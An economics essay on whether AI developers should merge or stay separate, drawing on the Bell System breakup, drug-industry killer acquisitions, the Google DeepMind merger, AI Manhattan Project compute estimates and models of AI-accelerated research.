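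A period is the time it takes others to notice a violation. If evaluators inside each company could detect a forbidden training run within days, firms would lose very little by waiting for the next period, and even five firms might keep their agreement. Good monitoring can therefore partly substitute for having fewer firms. The calculation is too optimistic if a short burst of secret training would give a firm a lasting lead. Competition law could also block such an agreement, because it generally treats agreements between rivals to delay products as harmful to customers.

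A merged American developer wouldn't need an agreement with its former rivals in order to pause. Its closest competitors might be the Chinese developers, who have trailed by seven months on average. It could then pause for months instead of weeks without losing its lead, and perhaps longer if those developers depend on training their models on its answers. It would also have less reason to hurry because of Arrow's replacement effect, since a monopolist's new products partly replace profits it already earns. This weak incentive to innovate, usually a drawback of monopoly, would make it easier to slow down.

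The merged firm might not choose to slow down, though, because it would still want new sales. Its managers could also misjudge a model's danger, and there would be no competitor to take a different course. When there are five developers, the least cautious one can release a dangerous model even if the other four refuse, whereas a single developer's decision depends on how cautious its own managers are. Konwinski worries that a company in that position will come to see itself as the governor of the technology, and he thinks mistakes are easier to find when more researchers can examine the most advanced models.

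## What happened when research organisations were merged or broken up

Nobody can observe the same AI industry both with five frontier developers and with a single merged one. Economists who study real mergers and breakups therefore compare the affected firms or technologies with similar ones that didn't go through the change. They use the later record of this comparison group to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A case without a good comparison group can provide very little evidence about the effects of a merger or breakup.

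Some of the best evidence comes from the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. The US government made it share its patents in 1956 but didn't break it up until 1984, so economists can study the spread of ideas separately from the change in market structure.

### Sharing Bell's patents

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) controlled the Bell System, whose operating companies ran most American telephone lines and bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric. Scientists at AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Defense Department lobbied to keep the group whole because the department relied on Bell Labs' research. A consent decree settled the case in January 1956. It left the Bell System intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents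 free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents rose above those to the matched patents in 1955, after Bell had offered to license its patents, and fell back around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper puts the increase at 17% over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32% more often, and large, old companies only about 6% more.

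The increase came only from outside telecommunications. Other companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free too, but the patents were of little use to companies that couldn't sell the products. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit helped the independent semiconductor industry get started, partly through Bell's licences and partly because researchers such as William Shockley left to found companies. The effect extended beyond semiconductors. Watzinger and colleagues note that their main result doesn't depend on transistor patents, and that total patenting in the affected fields rose 25% over five years compared with similar fields.

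For AI, this suggests that a higher spillover rate can speed up innovation even if the number of firms stays the same, provided the firms that receive the ideas have the compute and customers to use them. It is weaker evidence about how sharing affects the firm that gives its ideas away. Bell built on its own patents only slightly less than before, but regulators set its profits as a permitted return on investment, and it didn't compete in the industries that benefited. If a government forced Anthropic to publish its training methods, Anthropic's direct rivals would benefit, so Anthropic would have more reason than Bell did to cut its research.

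### Breaking up Bell

By the 1970s, Bell had more than 80% of the American markets for local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Competitors complained that it wouldn't connect them to its local lines, and the government sued again in 1974. AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982. Two years later it gave up its local operating companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

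*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had at least five patents with 6,144 related groups in which it had fewer. Patenting in the two sets moved together until the breakup was announced. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). The increase was 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6% of all US patents.

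| Outcome | Estimated change after the breakup |
|---|---|
| Patents in Bell's technologies from all American inventors | +19% |
| The same, leaving out Bell and its successors | +21% |
| All patents from Bell and its successors | −24% |
| Highly cited patents from Bell and its successors | +37% |
| Number of narrow technology categories with new patents | +7% |

Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, but this drop was much smaller than the increase at other firms. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63% of the total increase, which means many of the firms that benefited already had relevant skills. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell group also increased their research spending, from about 4% to 6% of sales in 1983. This makes it less likely that patents rose merely because firms started to patent inventions they would once have kept secret.

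The figures for Bell itself are less reliable because no other company was much like it. Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial comparison from 49% of IBM's patent count, 40% of Kodak's and 11% of General Electric's, because this mix had tracked Bell's patenting before the settlement. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the settlement with AT&T. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the estimated fall at Bell is too large.

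The rise in highly cited patents might mean that Bell had held back inventions that threatened its existing business. In 1934, for instance, a Bell Labs researcher developed an answering machine, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared customers would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

The breakup was vertical, meaning it separated companies at different stages of the same business, and it didn't divide Bell Labs into competing laboratories. Its main effect was to open the market to Bell's competitors. The share of equipment that Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar 15% rise in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but that company had also used its control of oil transport to shut out rivals at other stages.

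These cases support opening a bottleneck more than having many separate laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI might be to separate a cloud company from its own AI developer if the cloud company were denying chips to the developer's rivals. At least one leading firm, xAI, instead rents a large data centre to a rival, Anthropic.

Splitting up an AI developer would be more like a horizontal breakup, which divides one firm into several that do the same thing. The Allies broke up the German chemical company IG Farben this way in 1952 because of its role in the war economy. Felix Poege's 2021 study found that patenting rose in the technologies where the breakup reduced concentration, mostly at German firms that hadn't belonged to IG Farben. This is the most relevant of the breakups, though post-war German chemistry is only loosely comparable to AI.

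### What became of Bell Labs

Patent counts from the 1980s could miss damage to research that takes decades to pay off. Bell Labs initially held up well. Scientists won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the leading prize in computing, for work they did there between 1982 and 1990. But according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*, Bell Labs had 300 to 400 people in basic physical science in the late 1970s and later only about 60. Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008), citing an article in *Nature*, reported that four scientists remained in its fundamental physics department by August 2008.

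The breakup probably contributed to Bell Labs' decline, because AT&T no longer had a monopoly's income to pay for long-term research. But Physics Today dates the staff cuts to a difficult market in the early 1990s, several years after the breakup, and further cuts followed as Lucent, the laboratory's later owner, shrank. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, however, argued at the end of the decade that the laboratory had returned to the forefront of industrial research after moving towards applied projects.

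Like Bell, other large American firms pulled back from research, especially in the physical sciences, according to *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025). Blaming the breakup for most of the decline at Bell Labs would therefore require evidence that basic research fell further there than at other large firms' laboratories.

The loss could still matter, whatever caused it. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, argue that universities and small firms can't fully replace corporate laboratories, which combined many disciplines at a large scale. They think the shift away from these laboratories slowed the conversion of science into products, at least for a time. A breakup could therefore increase innovation in the first decade but weaken the basic research behind innovation in later decades.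 Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end in 1990, so they can't rule out this later effect.

### Drug mergers and killer acquisitions

Drug companies often merge when important patents are about to expire and they have little in development, so their research might have shrunk even without a merger. In 2007 Patricia Danzon, Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson compared large drug companies that had merged with similar ones that hadn't. Research spending changed by similar amounts in both groups. But in 2019 Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale found that research and patenting fell substantially after European drug mergers, both at the merged firms and at their competitors.

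Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed individual drug projects instead of whole companies to test whether buyers shut down acquired projects to protect sales of similar drugs they already own. They found that development was 23.4% lower for acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left.

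They estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions, which buyers made solely to end a project and prevent competition. These purchases were disproportionately common just below the size that would have attracted antitrust scrutiny, which is hard to explain if the buyers only discovered later that the drugs were poor. But the estimate implies that more than nine in ten acquisitions had some other purpose. Economists traditionally expect such deals to move an invention to a firm that can make better use of it.

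A large AI developer that bought a neolab would find it harder to suppress an idea than a drug company would, because a patent can keep others from using a molecule, while AI researchers can often leave and try the same approach elsewhere. An acquisition could still end a line of research without the buyer intending it. If Meta had succeeded in buying Safe Superintelligence, for example, it might have moved the team to more urgent work on its own models.

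### Working nearby for different employers

Researchers can benefit from being near each other without sharing an employer. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors. Those who moved to cities with many other inventors in their field produced more and better patents than they had before. Lasting differences in talent can't explain this, because the comparison is between the same people before and after a move, but some may have moved just as their careers were taking off.

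The decline of the photography company Kodak in Rochester, New York, avoids this problem because the city's cluster shrank around inventors who stayed. Between 1996 and 2007, the decline made inventors at other Rochester employers 20–32% less productive than inventors elsewhere, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019). A weaker local economy might explain part of the fall, but any benefit these inventors had gained from Kodak's researchers didn't depend on a shared employer.

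Moretti also estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would reduce the number of patents by 11%. That reduction would come from moving inventors apart, not from dividing them among companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a merger would hardly bring their researchers physically closer. It would let them discuss work they now keep secret, but Moretti's estimates don't measure the value of this.

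### Google Brain and DeepMind

The main merger between leading AI research groups took place within Google. The company had owned DeepMind since 2014, but DeepMind and Google's Brain team ran separate research programmes and both trained large language models. On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the two would merge to form Google DeepMind. He argued that a single team with Google's compute would make much faster progress. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind became head of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had helped found Brain, became Google's chief scientist.

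Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models that December, and by November 2026 its models were near the top of the main rankings. Google became a stronger competitor after the April 2023 merger, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the merger was the reason. Over the same period, Anthropic went from trailing OpenAI to the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index without merging with anyone, so a lab could make large gains in those years without a merger.

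Google also had more compute than any competitor, and the success of ChatGPT gave it a strong reason to hurry. To separate these causes, an economist would need a comparison group that resembled Google in every important respect except the merger. There are only four other American frontier developers, and all of them changed strategy and bought far more chips in the same years. The study of Bell's breakup could use thousands of other technology groups for comparison.

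Dean has since left Google, but senior researchers have also left OpenAI and Meta, so departures don't settle the matter either. Internal records would be more useful because they could show how many duplicated projects Google stopped, whether the people on them moved to something different, and how long researchers waited for compute before and after the merger.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people have proposed a much larger merger, in which a government would combine the leading private developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that by around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking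 whether it needed such a programme.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend. They arrived at this figure in two ways:

- **From a budget.** At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.8% of US economic output, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if 80% went on hardware and a dollar bought 30% more computing power each year.
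- **From expected chip sales.** If American firms kept buying chips at the rate the trend suggested, they would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. Using nearly all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government gave the project priority.

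The second calculation relies on chips that companies would probably have bought anyway, so most of the speed-up comes from putting them in one project and devoting more of them to a single training run. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, a speed-up of about a year. Four large technology companies have since planned to spend a combined total of about three times the Apollo-sized budget in 2026, though not all of it on frontier AI.

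Even with enough chips, the project might not save two years. Developers usually run a series of smaller tests before a very large run, and more chips can't shorten every step. A war over Taiwan could both prompt the government to start the project and interrupt its supply of chips. Berg and Ho also left out the higher prices that such a large buyer might have to pay.

### What pooling training compute gains

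In a simplified example of what consolidation is worth, five equal labs each have one unit of training compute, and their compute grows fivefold a year.

| | At the merger | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab if they stay separate | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| The merged lab | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The merged lab always has five times as much compute as a separate lab would have had, but it never gets more than one year ahead. More generally, if *n* equal labs merge and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the gain in years is log *n* / log *g*. Two labs would gain about five months at fivefold growth. If growth slowed to twofold a year, five labs would gain 2.3 years, so merging saves more time when compute grows more slowly.

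A year of compute growth alone also produces less than a year of AI progress, because methods improve during that year too. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their product grows 15-fold, so a one-off fivefold increase in compute equals about seven months of progress. In Mertens and colleagues' main estimate, five times as much compute would raise a model's score on their test from 50% to about 63%.

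A merger still gives a one-time lead rather than a faster rate of progress when methods work better at larger scale. If a method's compute-equivalent gain rises with the 0.28 power of compute, as in the comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, a fivefold increase in compute has the effect of about an eightfold one. But each year of ordinary compute growth is amplified in the same way, so the merged lab's lead is still one year.

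A merger would have a rate effect if it made some input grow faster year after year. A government project might do this if it permanently sped up the construction of chip factories and power plants. A large lead might also bring in enough revenue to buy compute faster, at least until chips ran short. Ending duplicated research would raise the number of new ideas at first, but in Jones's model the gain would level off as ideas got harder to find. A lasting effect is more plausible if better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

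By the same arithmetic, a merger could easily lose its fivefold gain. This would happen if combining five companies' staff, software and data centres delayed the next training run by a year, or if the merged lab's compute grew more slowly than the separate labs' compute would have.

| Yearly growth in the merged lab's compute, compared with fivefold for separate labs | Time until the gain disappears |
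|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 15 years |
| 4-fold | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3 years |

A single lab might well buy compute more slowly, since it would no longer have domestic rivals to outspend. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China could respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't decide whether a single project would be faster, and tentatively opposes one mainly because it would concentrate power.

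Forethought also describes a partial merger, in which one project trains the main model and many companies adapt it and compete to sell access. This would pool compute for training while keeping some competition in products, much as the 1984 breakup left regional monopolies in control of local telephone lines but let other firms compete to supply them. But the companies would depend on the project's continued permission. Bell's competitors were in a similar position before the breakup, when Bell could refuse to connect them.

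Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses a project shared by several countries. Even if every country joined, it would have only about 1.4 times the compute of an American project, because most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. If compute grows fivefold a year, the difference equals two and a half months of growth. Adding only China's compute would equal about one month. An international project would therefore affect the pace of progress mainly by changing whether countries race each other.

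## When AI systems do the research

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A lab can run them on its own chips to write code, launch experiments and check the results, so it can use compute to get research labour. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

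In the earlier example, five firms have equal numbers of researchers but hold 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the compute. If agents do three-quarters of the work and each firm runs them in proportion to its compute, the Herfindahl index for research labour rises from 2,000 to about 2,700. Without hiring anyone, the largest firm increases its share of research labour from 20% to 42.5%.

Using AI systems to do research weakens the contrast between scaling compute and finding new ideas. If AI systems running on chips can do the work of researchers, an industry that concentrates its compute also concentrates much of the labour used to find ideas.

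The example overstates the change, because an hour of agent work is worth less than an hour of a good researcher's time. Agents also use chips that the lab could use for experiments. OpenAI said in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, though the share probably started very low.

### When progress feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models what happens when AI improves AI research. Its lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model's main loop has three steps.

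1. Researchers find better algorithms, so a given amount of training compute goes further.
2. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, even if it uses no more compute than the last one.
3. The more capable model helps researchers find further algorithms.

The paper measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of the loop. A second, shorter loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. If compute and the number of human researchers stay constant, progress accelerates on its own when

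effect of existing algorithms on new ones + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new algorithms) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the yearly improvement also doubles, the growth rate stays the same.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the output of new algorithms by 0.2%. The sum is 0.4 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.8. When efficiency doubles, yearly improvement rises only 1.74-fold, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If each 1% of capability instead raises the output of new algorithms by 0.4%, the sum is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling. AI speeds up research in both cases, but in the first case the lab has to keep adding people or chips to maintain the growth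 rate.

The paper rewrites this condition so that it can be compared with real data: the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the long-run return to research effort, the ratio λ/β in Jones's model, which the paper sets at 1. The second is 6.5, which corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency doubles. The third is the increase in research effort from one more index point. Given the first two values, each point must raise research productivity by about 15% to meet the condition.

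The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. The loop therefore has a little over half the strength it needs. Reaching the threshold would have required the same 16 points to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

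Even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain works out to only 4.4% per point. Gains on human tasks also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. However, the 9% figure is an average over a period when agents were improving, so the latest models may contribute more per point.

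The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% estimate. If the return to research is about 2, as Anson Ho's higher estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but 4.4% would not.

A loop that passes the threshold may also drop back below it, an episode the paper calls a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the whole run still needs about half its original compute. Further progress then depends on the process that AI hasn't improved.

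### More AI researchers or better ones

Most models of this loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

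Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The table uses his formula and baseline assumptions to show research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
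|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |

Even unlimited AI labour can't raise output more than 5.9-fold when AI can do only half the tasks, because people still have to do the other half. When AI labour only equals human labour, extending it to more tasks adds nothing, because the lab has to divide the same agents among more tasks. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

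To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. His estimated return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

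Efficiency barely meets its condition, at 1.07. In his baseline, the inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. But he combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. When he varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations, both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

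This result puts AI research closer to the threshold than the September estimate does, and it suggests that the cost of running agents matters more than how many tasks they can do. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so his result describes what AI labour could achieve if researchers always had enough chips for their experiments.

### What the companies report

The companies' own figures differ widely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain is the median answer from a survey of 130 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic cautions that both figures overstate the real benefit.

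In September, Anthropic published a broader measure. It sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it hasn't published the task list, so outsiders can't check the result.

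These figures don't measure the speed of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Bottlenecks explain much of the difference. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

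Estimates also differ on how much faster labour speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough. If Redwood is right, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace. Anthropic's August statement fits either a smaller gain or a weaker link between labour and progress.

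METR has tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1% speed-up takes human contributors about $2,500 worth of labour. Agents found some improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. If other research works like this, ten times the compute won't by itself give a firm ten times the discoveries. However, the data on agents' progress per dollar come from a single run on one task.

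Other outside assessments are similarly cautious. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index started rising faster in early 2024, but that was before coding agents were widely used. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that the public evidence is too patchy to measure research automation because it depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

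### Whether the leader could pull away

The threshold also determines whether a leader's advantage grows or shrinks. In a simple example, two firms have the same compute and staff and learn nothing from each other, but one has algorithms twice as efficient as the other's. If the elasticities sum to 0.8, the leader's efficiency grows 13% more slowly than the follower's, and the lead shrinks. If they sum to 1.2, the leader's efficiency grows 15% faster, and the lead widens.

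In both cases the follower stays the same number of weeks behind, because it is on the same path. But as progress accelerates, more of it happens in those weeks. If progress became ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal 16 months of progress at today's pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that even small gaps in technical skill between firms could turn into large gaps in capability and power.

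A leader with more compute can run more agents and advance faster. Below the threshold, a constant advantage in compute produces a lead that eventually levels off. Above it, the lead compounds until something else runs short. A better model can also bring in revenue to buy more chips, although AI companies still fund much of their spending with investors' money.

If AI systems speed up research, copying will limit the leader's advantage only if copying speeds up too. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months. If progress were five times faster, the same four-month delay would leave a follower behind by as much progress as now takes 20 months. Agents could help followers reconstruct a method, but followers can't train on the answers of a model that its developer keeps private.

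Released models spread research labour more directly, because rivals can rent them. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of agent work a day at public prices. Giving 100 researchers that much for 250 working days would cost $15 million. Giving them as much as the top tenth of users, who use $7,000 or more a day, would cost at least $175 million, or about four-fifths of what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in a year. A small company can therefore afford ordinary use of the same agents, but not the heaviest use. The leader's remaining advantage depends on how much better its private model is than the one it sells.

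Safety rules can reduce the benefit of a private model. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. OpenAI moved most of those chips to other models, so it lost some use of its best model but little of its total compute.

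A shortage of experiment compute would also slow a runaway leader. Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave open the possibility that researchers and experiment compute are poor substitutes, in which case extra agents would produce ideas that nobody could test. The shortage would keep the lead from compounding, but followers wouldn't necessarily catch up, because the leader would still have the most chips for experiments.

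Followers would gain more if researchers found methods that work well in small training runs. Past methods may benefit so much from scale partly because researchers were looking for methods that do, at a time when compute was growing quickly. If compute were fixed, people or AI agents might look instead for methods that work well in small runs, which would be easier for smaller firms to use.

A leader can pull away through its algorithms alone only if three conditions hold. The loop must stay above the threshold even after accounting for experiments, the leader's private model must be well ahead of anything rivals can rent, and the leader must find new methods faster than its existing ones leak. If any condition fails, rivals can stay within reach unless the leader also keeps increasing its compute faster than they do.

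Ilya Sutskever expects rivals to stay close behind the leading AI company. He told Patel that when one company has made an advance, others have scrambled to produce something similar and then pushed prices down. He also expects companies to specialise, because each will have spent heavily on learning a particular kind of work. Patel objected that the first company with a system that learns like a person could assign a copy to every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen.

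### A million copies of one researcher

When Patel asked Sutskever what a lab would gain from a million copies of him, Sutskever said there would be diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". In the idea production function, λ would be low because the copies would repeat each other's work.

Copies of a model don't all behave identically, because a model's answers are partly random. Suppose a model picks one approach to a research problem 70% of the time and each of three others 10% of the time. Ten copies working independently would try about three different approaches on average, and 100 would almost certainly try all four. Another 1,000 copies could test those four more thoroughly but wouldn't add a fifth.

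A second firm's model would widen the search most if it tried approaches the first model never would. If it chose from the same four approaches but most often picked a different one, five copies of each model would try 3.3 different approaches on average, only slightly more than ten copies of one model. Dividing research among firms therefore adds little variety if their models choose from the same approaches.

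Patel's remark that different companies' models are very similar is an impression, not a measurement of the research those models would propose. Sutskever attributes the similarity to shared pre-training data, which is plausible but doesn't show how large the remaining differences are. A direct test would be to give models from several firms the same open research problems, then compare the number of distinct proposals with the number one model produces in the same total number of attempts. Distillation between firms would tend to reduce the differences.

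One firm could also create variety on purpose. Patel said making a model's answers more random just produces gibberish. Sutskever suggested showing each agent what the others are working on and rewarding it for doing something different. A firm could also train several models on different tasks, or rent models from its rivals. These methods would make the number of firms matter less, but managers would still have to give computing time to approaches they thought unlikely to work.

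Groups of AI agents can already be productive on a well-defined problem. In an Anthropic experiment reported by The Next Web, nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The comparison doesn't show how much working in parallel helped, because the agents and the researchers differed in other ways besides their number.

For now, the variety of research depends mostly on people. OpenAI says its researchers set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents write. Agents can make each person's ideas easier to test, which lets a single firm explore more directions if it has enough compute for experiments. Having several firms still helps because different people decide what each firm's agents work on. That advantage would shrink if firms handed those decisions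 to similar models.
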